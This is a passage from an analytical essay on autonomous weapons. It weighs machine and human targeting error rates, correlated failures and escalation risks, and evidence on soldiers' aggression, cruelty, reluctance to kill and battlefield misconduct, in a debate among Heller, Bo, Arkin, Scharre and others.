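### Unrecorded errors and unfamiliar conditions

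In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo doubts that anyone can compare the errors of AI with those of people when there are no statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his answer to his critics, calls this a legitimate concern, but replies that psychologists have still studied how soldiers decide and that armies have extensive records of how well soldiers shoot. In a simulation of combat with 2,000 American soldiers, for example, a quarter failed to hit at least 23 of 40 targets, the minimum for the Army's lowest marksmanship rating. However, this result measures how often soldiers hit their targets, while the dispute is mainly about how well they identify them.

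Bo is right about the missing statistics, but if nobody knows how often soldiers misidentify people, nobody can say whether machines do better or worse. It then matters who has to prove what. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* proposes assigning the burden differently for different arguments. Heller assigns it to the state that wants to use the weapon, which must show that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers in that combat situation. His condition is stricter than it first sounds, because a state could hardly meet it without a human error rate for the situation, except perhaps where there are almost no civilians to hit.

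Bo also objects that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. For example, the Air Force recognition program was right only 25 per cent of the time after a change of sensor. Heller answers that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can prepare them for everything or make them fear for their lives as combat does. A machine can train continuously in far more situations, and its training doesn't have to reproduce fear to be realistic.

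Practice in a simulator, however, covers only the situations its designers thought of. If a program makes no errors in 300 test engagements, its error rate in similar engagements is probably below 1 per cent, because a program that erred more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The test doesn't establish the error rate in other kinds of engagement. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS report, Scharre (2016) expects autonomous systems to perform better than people under normal conditions but to "fail badly" outside the limits of their programming, because they can't step back from their instructions and use common sense. A soldier who sees a strange vehicle may be puzzled and hold his fire, which is a plausible advantage, although it didn't protect the grass-cutters in Afghanistan.

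Heller also argues that armies are more likely to improve their machines than their soldiers. Engineers have reduced bias in some civilian AI systems, whereas the known methods for reducing human bias require slow, deliberate thought, which soldiers under fire have no time for. This is good evidence that machines will improve faster, but it doesn't show which makes fewer errors now.

### Errors of the weapon and errors of its user

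Most armies plan to combine people and software, so Bo thinks asking which is better misses the point. People choose the training data, label it and decide what counts as suspicious, such as frequent changes of phone number. The software then influences what other people decide, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. When such a system kills the wrong person, there may be no single error to attribute to either the people or the software.

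Heller replies that some states will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, and that too much trust in software does harm only when its advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the harm comes from a person overruling it. He writes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. The experiment with the students who played factory inspectors supports him, since some of them would have done better by always following the machine. But his rule assumes we already know how far to trust the weapon, which is the point in dispute. We might also trust the same weapon to attack warships on the open sea but not trucks in a town.

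Nathan Wood (2024) deals with this problem better in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He thinks it rarely makes sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable without specifying the task and the user. He would therefore compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones.

An autonomous weapon's error rate can depend heavily on who uses it. A weapon might pick the wrong target 1 per cent of the time in open desert and 20 per cent of the time in towns. Its overall error rate would be about 2 per cent under a careful commander who used it in towns for only one attack in 20, but 10.5 per cent under a careless one who used it there for half of his attacks. Heller argues for certifying weapons before use instead of controlling them during it, but his case would have to cover the commander as well as the software. Cummings (2019), whose idea of certification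 Heller adopts, warns in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the engineers who have to divide work between people and technology are often unclear about the limits of both.

A drawback of Wood's approach is that if reliability depends on the user, one army's good results don't show that another army would do as well with the same weapon. The first army's results may also get worse when its trained operators leave.

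### Whether obeying the law is a matter of classification

Some of these errors are legal ones. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and the principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bo holds that complying with either principle takes judgement about context, so a classifier's score can't measure compliance. Heller answers that the law mostly depends on things anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and one who wants to surrender becomes protected only when he shows it, for example by raising his hands.

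He is right about many cases, but some facts that decide a target's status aren't visible in the image. Trabucco and Heller use the example of a civilian truck parked where enemy forces are operating. A weapon has to identify it as a vehicle, then as a truck, then as civilian, and finally as carrying building supplies for civilian use. The last step may require looking under a tarpaulin or finding out where the truck is going. The truck would be a lawful target if it carried ammunition. Heller himself accepts that some situations need human understanding, such as one in which children point realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother shouts at them to stop.

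In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) also thinks critics misread the law, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states.

Proportionality is harder to test. Heller considers its assessments so subjective that they often defy even human judgement. If so, there is often no right answer against which to count the errors of soldiers or machines. A trial could still measure how well each predicts the number of civilians an attack would kill, and Heller expects machines to do better at this part of the assessment.

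### Schwarz and Renic's objection

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, accuse Heller of comparing a flawed human with an ideal machine. They want him to compare humans with weapons as armies actually use them, with poor data and pressure to attack more targets faster. They point to medicine, where developers promised too much and AI has had mixed results. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith".

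The charge that the comparison is rigged is fair for Heller's figures, because he judges soldiers under stress but quotes machine results from much easier settings. He concedes part of the point in his answer, where he calls the superiority of machines a prediction that could prove wrong and says he would join the campaign for a ban if it did.

Schwarz and Renic also suggest that comparing people and machines isn't productive, because only humans can understand what it means to kill. Heller replies that anyone who rejects the comparison must reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians. That follows, and some critics accept it. Their objection doesn't depend on the number of errors, so error rates can't settle it.

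### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of errors gives human operators and machines the same task, information and time. If a person studies a picture for ten minutes and the software processes it in a tenth of a second, the results should include both times.

Machines and human operators need to be compared on the same cases. Trabucco and Heller suggest that an autonomous weapon that performs poorly at distinction should attack only targets whose status is beyond question. That is sensible in war, but it would make a comparison of combat records misleading, because soldiers would be left with the difficult cases. The error rates below are invented.

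| | Error rate, easy cases | Error rate, difficult cases | Cases handled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1% | 20% | 1,000 easy | 10 |
| Soldiers | 0.8% | 15% | 500 easy, 500 difficult | 79 |

The machines appear from the records to be almost eight times as accurate as the soldiers, although they are worse at both kinds of case.

The test also needs a record of the errors made by both machines and soldiers, including the targets they missed. In war, a machine may log every engagement, while a patrol that shoots a farmer may report him as a fighter. The machine would then look worse only because its mistakes were recorded. The test must include a realistic number of civilians, because the positive predictive value depends on it, and an adversary who adapts, for example by building decoys after seeing what the software attacks. Trabucco and Heller's research plan lists the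 abilities that each legal principle requires and compares soldiers with machines on each of them, now and in the future, but it includes no step for an enemy who changes his behaviour.

No published comparison meets all of these conditions.

| Comparison | Same task, information and time | Errors recorded on both sides | Realistic civilians | Adversary who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfights, 2020 | Same task, but software received exact data | Yes | None | Partly: the pilot changed tactics |
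| Drone races, 2022–2026 | Same course, different sensors | Times and crashes | None | Partly: pilots changed tactics |
| Maven and Army analysts, reported 2024 | Unclear | Apparently only the share correctly identified | Not reported | Not reported |
| US Air Force planning experiments, 2025 | Same kind of task, very different times | Share of workable plans | Not reported | Not reported |
| Brave1 drone trial, 2026 | No human pilots | Pass or fail, software only | None reported | None reported |

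The races and dogfights come closest, but they test flying and include nobody the competitors could wrongly attack. The comparison of Maven with analysts tests the relevant task, but its conditions are mostly unknown.

A proper trial would have to be large because the important errors are probably rare. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 engagements each for the machines and the human operators. Such a trial is feasible with software and recorded video. It would be much harder with exhausted, frightened soldiers, who Heller thinks are the ones that matter for the comparison.

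### Equal averages and unequal risks

Even a perfect comparison of averages would not show how the errors are distributed. If 100 human crews each had an independent 3 per cent chance of making a serious error on any given day, they would make three errors a day on average. The chance of ten or more errors on the same day would be about one in a thousand, so such a day would occur roughly once every three years.

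Now suppose 100 copies of one program replace the crews and work perfectly on 98 per cent of days. On the other 2 per cent, something the designers didn't foresee, such as an unusual kind of haze, makes every copy fail. The program makes two errors a day on average, a third fewer than the crews, but about seven times a year all 100 weapons fail together.

The formula for the variance of the number of errors shows how much depends on this. If each of $n$ crews or weapons errs with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

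$$\mathrm{Var} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The standard deviation is 1.7 errors for the independent crews, where $\rho$ is 0, and 14 for the identical programs, where $\rho$ is 1.

Clustered errors are worse than scattered ones when harm grows faster than the number of errors. An air force that loses one aircraft a week to friendly fire can replace them, but losing 50 in an afternoon might lose it the war. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons of the same type turn on friendly forces because of a hack, a software error or enemy manipulation. An enemy who discovers a shared fault can also choose when to exploit it.

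Human crews aren't fully independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same system, and everyone who relies on the same outdated database will have the same school on the list by mistake. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation for the crews from 1.7 to about 4. One advantage of shared software faults is that engineers who find one can correct it in every copy. An army could reduce the danger by buying programs from several developers, although programs trained on the same pictures may still share some faults.

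### Failure at machine speed

A single faulty weapon can also do more harm than a single mistaken soldier, because it may repeat the error before anyone stops it. Scharre assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon usually works and obeys the law, so his warning applies even if Heller is right about averages. He divides the risk into the probability of a failure and the damage that the weapon can do before a person corrects it. For a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets, this amounts to

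$$\text{expected wrong attacks} = P(\text{failure}) \times \text{attacks per minute} \times \text{minutes until someone stops it}$$

A faulty weapon with 20 munitions that attacks twice a minute would make one wrong attack if a person had to approve each attack and noticed the fault after the first. It would make four if a supervisor needed two minutes to notice and intervene, and 20 if nobody was watching. The last is Scharre's extreme case, in which a weapon keeps attacking until its magazine is empty. An unsupervised weapon that failed one-twentieth as often as a weapon needing approval for each attack would do the same expected harm.

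The human fail-safe works only if the person can see that something is wrong. In 2003, people were involved in the Patriot batteries' decisions to fire, but ten days after one battery shot down a British jet, Patriot missiles destroyed an American one. Human involvement may have delayed the second error, but it didn't prevent it.

Rival systems could also escalate a conflict even if each worked as designed, and testing one weapon alone can't reveal this danger. If one ship's program responds to a radar lock with a warning shot, and the other ship's program responds to a warning shot with a missile, the two could start a battle in seconds. Neither would have misidentified anything, so the battle wouldn't be counted in any error rate.

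The usual analogy is the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the day, much of that within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators found that an automatic five-second pause in one important market had helped prices to stabilise. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most absurd trades. Opposing armies have no exchange that could halt both sides, and nobody can reverse a missile strike. However, trading programs interact constantly, while armed forces could require a person to approve the first shot. No war is known to have escalated through machines reacting to one another, so the danger remains theoretical.

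### Accuracy and the number of strikes

A lower error rate doesn't reduce the total harm if the army attacks much more often. If $N$ is the number of strikes, $e$ the share that hit the wrong target and $d$ the average number of civilians killed by each of those errors, then

$$\text{civilians killed by mistake} = N \times e \times d$$

Halving the error rate while tripling the number of strikes raises the number of mistaken strikes by half. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day of the war against Iran as were possible before, the error rate would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

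More strikes may also raise the error rate. An army normally starts with the targets it is surest of, and a faster process lets it go on to attack targets it is less sure of. If 95 per cent of the first 100 targets are right but only 85 per cent of the next 900 are, the first group contains five mistakes and the second 135.

Still, extra strikes don't always add harm. If accurate drones replace artillery, fewer shells fall on the houses around the target. More strikes early in a war might also shorten it. Schwarz and Renic expect speed and volume to prevail, because the people who build these systems treat both as the key to greater lethality. Finding out whether more strikes cause more harm overall would require counting civilian deaths over whole campaigns, and even those counts would be hard to interpret, since no two campaigns are alike.

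Greater accuracy could also lead to more wars. Democracies are less willing to fight when they expect many of their own soldiers to die, and machines would reduce those losses. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it. He cites experiments in two Western countries in which people supported military action less when it killed more foreign civilians. A weapon that spared civilians would therefore weaken another restraint on going to war. But he adds that the same is true of high-altitude bombing and even sniper rifles, and that a ban would also force countries defending themselves, such as Ukraine, to risk soldiers instead of machines.

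## Hostile motives in human combatants, and what follows if a weapon has none

Soldiers sometimes kill people they know to be civilians, out of rage, for revenge, for pleasure or because a superior has told them to. An autonomous weapon has no such motives of its own, so its supporters expect fewer crimes if it replaces soldiers. How many fewer depends on which motives lead soldiers to kill civilians.

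### Reactive and predatory aggression

Psychologists and biologists commonly distinguish two kinds of aggression. *Reactive aggression* is driven by anger or fear and usually follows a threat or provocation. *Predatory aggression* is planned violence in pursuit of some gain, and the attacker may be calm. In November 2005, American Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha after a roadside bomb had killed one of their own. Those killings look largely reactive. A militia that surrounds a village to take its land is committing predatory aggression.

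The clearest evidence that rage and hunting are distinct comes from cats. In 1962 Marvin Wasman and John Flynn reported passing a weak current through different parts of a cat's hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. At some sites the cat hissed, its hair stood up and it struck out with its claws. At others, further to the side, it quietly stalked a rat and bit it. So the cat's brain has at least partly separate circuits for the two behaviors.

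The human evidence is thinner. In 1998 Adrian Raine and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 murderers and 41 other people. The nine who had killed impulsively showed less activity than the comparison group in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to restrain impulses. The 15 who had planned their killings had nearly normal prefrontal activity. Both groups of murderers showed unusually high activity in deeper regions on the right side, so they seemed to differ more in control than in the urge itself. One group had only nine people, so the finding is suggestive at best.

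In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham applies the distinction to humans and calls the second kind "proactive". Physical fights within a community are far rarer among people than among chimpanzees, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But groups of both species kill outsiders by surprise when they outnumber them. Wrangham concludes that humans have a low tendency to reactive aggression and a high tendency to proactive aggression. If he is right, most killing in war is unlike that of a soldier who loses his temper.

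Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that psychologists should give up a closely related distinction, between hostile and instrumental aggression, because a single act can have both motives. A man may plan his revenge for weeks and still be furious when he takes it. People who often commit one kind of aggression also tend to commit the other. These are good reasons not to classify individual killers as one type or the other, but they don't undermine the evidence from the cats. The distinction also remains useful for weapons, because removing a soldier's anger from an attack doesn't remove the planning of the people who ordered it.

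### Fighters who enjoyed violence

Some soldiers find killing pleasurable in itself. Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and Maggie Schauer, psychologists at the University of Konstanz, called this *appetitive aggression* in *Fascination violence* (2010). They believe it developed from hunting, that most people are capable of it, and that upbringing and law normally restrain it until war removes those limits.

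To measure enjoyment of violence, Weierstall and Elbert (2011) wrote a 15-item questionnaire, with items such as whether a victory is more fun when the opponent bleeds. They tested it on 1,632 former fighters from several wars. Those who enjoyed one aspect of violence tended to enjoy the others.

The group then studied how this enjoyment relates to post-traumatic stress. Among 269 Rwandan prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the 1994 genocide, those with more appetitive aggression had fewer symptoms. The same was true of 51 German veterans of the Second World War, whose average age was almost 87. A veteran who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale had symptoms about 0.3 standard deviations lower, a modest difference. Tobias Hecker and colleagues interviewed some 200 former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that the violence they had committed was associated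 with worse symptoms among men who had been forced to join armed groups, but not among volunteers.

These studies are good evidence that some ordinary fighters, not just a few sadists, enjoy violence. They don't show how often that enjoyment leads to crimes. The men were describing feelings from years or decades earlier, and some may have exaggerated to seem tough or kept quiet out of shame. It is also unclear whether enjoying violence protects fighters from trauma or whether men who weren't traumatised by killing found it easier to enjoy. Most of the men studied came from militias and rebel groups, which often punished reluctance, so the results may not apply to a disciplined army.

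### Nell's hypothesis about cruelty

Predators kill their prey, but as far as anyone knows they don't set out to make it suffer. In *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), the psychologist Victor Nell tried to explain how human cruelty could have developed from predation. In his account, hunting evolved to be exciting because a predator has to risk injury and exhaustion before it eats. The prey's struggles, cries and blood became signs that a meal was close. Early humans inherited this excitement when they took up hunting. Then, perhaps 1.5 million years ago, they began to inflict pain on one another deliberately, which helped them punish rivals and hold power. Nell doesn't attribute cruelty to cats, because cruelty in his sense requires understanding that the victim suffers.

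The journal published objections alongside the article. Michael Potegal thought Nell had traced cruelty to the wrong animal behaviour. Animals also find it rewarding to fight their own species for dominance, and a torturer who humiliates a prisoner resembles a dominant animal more than a hungry one. The cat's separate circuits support Potegal, since fighting and hunting are different behaviours with different triggers. George Ainslie suggested that people may use cruelty to harden themselves against the pain of sympathy. Albert Bandura considered Nell's account murky and stressed how decent people switch off their moral standards, for example by calling their victims vermin or passing responsibility to a superior.

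Nell's sequence is hard to test because the fossil record can't show whether an animal felt excitement. Bandura's mechanisms are easier to observe. They are also more worrying for anyone who hopes to end atrocities by removing cruel soldiers, because they let people who take no pleasure in cruelty do terrible things, including people working in an office.

### What American soldiers in Iraq admitted

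Arkin's case for autonomous weapons, discussed below, relies heavily on a survey from the autumn of 2006, in which the Army asked troops about their treatment of civilians for the first time. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07. Final Report* (2006) presents anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Of these, 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third thought torture acceptable to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17 per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

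Press reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, said that about 10 per cent of those surveyed admitted abusing civilians or damaging their property. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat different figures for the soldiers, and also gives figures from a second survey in 2007.

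| Soldiers who said that they or their unit had done this, or that they would | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Ignored the rules of engagement (unit) | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36% | 34% |
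| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44% | 41% |

Soldiers had reason to hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, so the true rates may be higher. But the table covers only insults, broken property and blows, not murder, so it can't be used to estimate how many civilians these soldiers killed on purpose.

Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. This is the best support in the survey for a weapon without anger, but it also limits what such a weapon could achieve. If a share $q$ of soldiers is angry and angry soldiers misbehave $r$ times as often as the rest, then ending all anger would remove at most this share of the misconduct:

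$$\frac{q\,(r-1)}{1 + q\,(r-1)}$$

With a third of soldiers angry and $r = 2$, the result is 25 per cent, and it can't exceed 50 per cent even if every soldier is angry. These figures also hold only if anger caused the whole difference in misconduct, but heavy combat may have caused both. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress predicted nothing further once they had accounted for combat.

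One study tested ethics training, a cheaper remedy for soldiers' misconduct than replacing them with robots. In the winter of 2007–08, a division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of training, in which officers led discussions of scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. In one brigade, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers surveyed before the training admitted damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0 per cent of 421 surveyed about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

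The study had no untrained control group, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training. The training may also have taught soldiers which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the result counts against the view that misconduct is fixed by human nature. It does not show that training can remove the biases in judgement that Heller thinks it can hardly change, because a soldier may learn not to kick prisoners and still be unable to stop seeing a tool as a gun.

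### Soldiers who were reluctant to kill

Other works discuss soldiers who are too reluctant to kill. The most famous estimate comes from the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 25 per cent of infantrymen fired at the enemy in an engagement, even when they had the chance. He attributed this largely to a deep inhibition against killing.

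The figure is probably worthless as a measurement. Marshall said he had interviewed about 400 infantry companies soon after combat. If each interview took two days, the work would have taken more than two years without a break. Roger Spiller, a military historian who reviewed the evidence in 1988, found no trace of the statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks. An officer who had accompanied Marshall couldn't remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Robert Engen later read about 160 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war, and found no descriptions of large numbers of men who wouldn't shoot.

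Writers still cite Marshall's number despite this criticism. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, repeats it without a caveat and mistakes the 400 companies for 400 men. He adds that half of the American F-86 pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns. But a pilot may never meet an enemy aircraft, and a rifleman may see nobody to shoot at, so not firing isn't necessarily a sign of conscience. Heller, by contrast, writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. His source is a figure for soldiers who shot at the enemy in Vietnam, not for soldiers who killed.

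Better evidence of reluctance comes from what killing does to soldiers afterwards. Shira Maguen and colleagues studied 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom reported killing someone or being responsible for a death. That 40 per cent had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than the others with similar exposure to combat. Many people evidently find killing hard to live with, although these soldiers still did it. The Konstanz results are consistent with this, since a group can contain some men who enjoy killing and many who suffer from it.

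The reluctance matters to the argument about machines because it protects people. A weapon without anger has no reluctance either.

### Arkin's argument for a weapon without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that machines could behave better than soldiers. He accepts that they won't be perfect, but argues that they only have to obey the law of war more reliably than people, which he thinks is a low standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that "being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

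His first reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself. The effect can be large. The earlier rule for when to fire weighed the harm $c$ of killing a civilian against the harm $m$ of letting an enemy go. A frightened soldier also counts his own death if he waits too long. If $s$ is the weight he gives to that risk, he will fire when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m+s}$$

With $c = 9$, $m = 1$ and $s = 10$, the threshold falls from 90 to 45 per cent, so he will shoot at someone who is more likely than not a civilian. A robot with $s = 0$ can keep the 90 per cent threshold, move closer and let the other person fire first.

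Heller describes experiments that support the psychology behind this. In one, police officers had to decide whether suspects were armed or surrendering, and their error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent, when they were anxious. Infantry on a realistic shooting course fired at more targets, both friend and foe, under high stress. In another study, anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. Anger has similar effects, making soldiers more likely to ignore new information and take risks.

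But remote control also removes a soldier's fear for his own safety, since the pilot of a remote-controlled robot is as safe as the programmer of an autonomous one. The drone crews behind the mistaken strike in Kabul weren't in danger, though they feared for the troops at the airport. A robot guarding soldiers would also have to take their safety into account, which would lower its threshold for firing. An army might also program an expensive robot to protect itself. Arkin's argument therefore works best for a cheap robot that isn't defending anyone.

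Arkin's second reason is that engineers can leave out the emotions that lead to revenge and hysteria. His third is that a robot need not make new information fit existing expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. He also suggests that robots working beside soldiers could record and report crimes, and that their presence alone might prevent some. This could be valuable, given how few soldiers in Iraq would have reported a comrade, but the robot would need only a camera, not a gun.

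He is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He expects such robots to take a long time to develop, wants to limit them to narrow situations alongside soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they meet international standards. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a 2015 debate in Communications of the ACM, he says he isn't in favour of lethal autonomous weapons as such, but finds the present number of civilian casualties unacceptable. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. The claim that machines will behave better is an informed engineer's forecast, and no one has shown it to be true in a war.

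### Compassion and the refusal of orders

Human Rights Watch accepts that these weapons would feel no fear or anger, but objects that they would also lack compassion, which it calls "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". A soldier may decide not to shoot when he sees a child, or may refuse an order. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, but several of them refused to shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and got the survivors out.

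Heller answers that compassion can't prevent mistakes, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter sees no reason to spare him. He adds that soldiers in modern war have few chances to show compassion, since the person who fires a rocket may be 50 miles from the people it kills. When soldiers do meet civilians face to face, he thinks cruelty outweighs mercy. He cites a list of 20 conflicts, each with armed groups or governments deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

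One historical case gives some support to his low opinion of refusal. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, offered to excuse any of his older men who didn't feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. Christopher Browning writes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. He estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it; the rest killed about 1,500 people that day.

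Reluctance still made mass murder harder to organise. Heinrich Himmler and other SS leaders introduced gas vans partly because they worried about the strain on the men who shot people at close range. The owners of an autonomous weapon would not have that problem.

Nobody can say how many people soldiers have spared, because a decision not to shoot rarely leaves a record. Heller can count massacres, but his opponents have no way to count the ones that didn't happen, so his comparison is less reliable than it looks.

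His most interesting answer is that a machine could refuse too, because engineers could program it never to attack anything it classifies as civilian, whatever its commander says. Arkin's design stores the laws of war in memory that can be changed only with two people's permission. If it worked, such a weapon would refuse every time, which no army can expect of its soldiers. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* (2024) gives the example of a drone deep in enemy territory, out of contact with its operator, that detects women and children beside the vehicle it was sent to destroy. The drone can protect them only if it can call off its own mission.

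It is less certain whether armies would buy such a weapon. Arkin lists among the objections to his project that the military may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse. A commander may fear that the enemy will put children, or pictures of children, beside every tank. The two people who could change the rules would normally work for the same government.

### Weapons that always use the permission to kill

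*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they obey the law better than soldiers do. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants almost anywhere and at any time, but never requires them to. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a Fascist soldier in his sights who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to kill him, but he didn't shoot, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature".

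Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would make the use of this permission routine. If soldiers attack 900 of every 1,000 lawful targets they see and machines attack all of them, 100 more people may die without any breach of the law. They also value human choice itself, because as long as a person decides, both the attacker and the target can believe that events might turn out differently. They regard this as part of human dignity.

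Heller doubts that mercy of this kind is always good. He retells a Second World War story from Anzio in Italy, where British soldiers found a German enjoying the spring sunshine and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. The German may have gone on to kill others. Heller adds that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending its country.

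The first part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument seems better than the second. Commanders could reduce extra deaths by setting stricter limits on a weapon than the law requires, for example by programming it to attack vehicles but not lone soldiers. This would save Orwell's man, but through a rule made in advance rather than a change of heart. If what matters is that the outcome is open, a weapon that spared one target in ten at random would be enough, yet hardly anyone would call that dignified. So the value must lie in being spared by someone who recognises a fellow human, which brings the argument back to compassion.

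They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified despite their objection, and that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken that objection. They see few signs that any state plans to build the second kind of weapon.

### When atrocity is policy

Arkin lists twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, which he takes from the humanitarian scholar Hugo Slim. They include revenge and the lust for power, but also punishing a population into obedience, removing boys who might become fighters, and helping to win the war. Arkin writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so.

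An autonomous weapon has no hostile motives, but that doesn't help its victims much. If a drone's owners define males over 15 as targets, it will attack them without hatred and without any belief that they are future enemies. In the Iraq survey, 17 per cent of soldiers and Marines wanted to treat all non-combatants as insurgents. In a human army, the other 83 per cent hinder them, but if one of the 17 per cent writes the target definition for a weapon, every copy will apply it.

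Heller's list of 20 conflicts is therefore weaker support for him than he thinks. Killing on that scale usually has the backing of a government or the leaders of an armed group, who wouldn't choose weapons that refuse to take part. Schwarz and Renic, who expect war with autonomous weapons to become less humane, describe a long history of systematic killing in which perpetrators worked methodically through categories of people. By Wrangham's distinction, Arkin's robot would be free of reactive aggression but could carry out someone else's predatory aggression very efficiently.

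### How much of the harm comes from malice

Armies that try to obey the law probably kill only a small share of their civilian victims out of malice. Misidentification caused 50 to 70 per cent of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the estimates already mentioned. Many of the rest were people near a real target whose deaths a commander had accepted as a risk. That leaves few casualties that could be murders, though armies have obvious reasons to record a murder as something else.

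The proportions are very different if all sides in a war are included. *The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (Madelyn Hicks and colleagues, 2009) analysed 60,481 violent civilian deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, using a database built mainly from press reports. A third of the victims were captured and then executed, and 29 per cent of those bore marks of torture. In the Rwandan genocide, in which at least half a million people died, almost all the killing was deliberate.

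A weapon without motives would prevent only the deliberate killings that its owners didn't want. Suppose 5 per cent of the civilians killed by one army are murdered by soldiers who break its rules, and the other 95 per cent die through error or accepted risk. Replacing the soldiers with such weapons would prevent at most the 5 per cent. If a militia kills 90 per cent of its victims on purpose and nearly always on orders, replacing its men might prevent 1 or 2 per cent of the deaths, and would remove the few men who refuse such orders.

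Fear and anger also cause some of the errors, so a weapon that feels neither could reduce them. If misidentification accounts for half of an army's civilian victims, and fear for a fifth of the misidentifications, ending fear would spare another 10 per cent of the victims, twice as many as ending murder in the first example. The figure of a fifth is a guess, because the experiments tested frightened people on shooting ranges and nobody has measured the share in war. The saving would disappear if the weapon made as many new errors as it prevented.

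## Whether artificial agents would acquire hostile motives

As far as public descriptions show, the software in present autonomous weapons contains nothing that resembles a wish to harm. A typical drone has a recogniser that labels objects, a tracker that follows one of them through the video, and a rule that steers the drone towards it. Engineers set the objective of each part. To train a recogniser, for example, they repeatedly adjust it to reduce

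$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the score that the recogniser gives to the correct label. If it scores a picture of a tank as 67 per cent "tank", $L$ is 0.40, and at 90 per cent it falls to 0.11. The tank's crew don't appear in the calculation. With pictures of tractors and a different payload, the same program could deliver spare parts to farmers.

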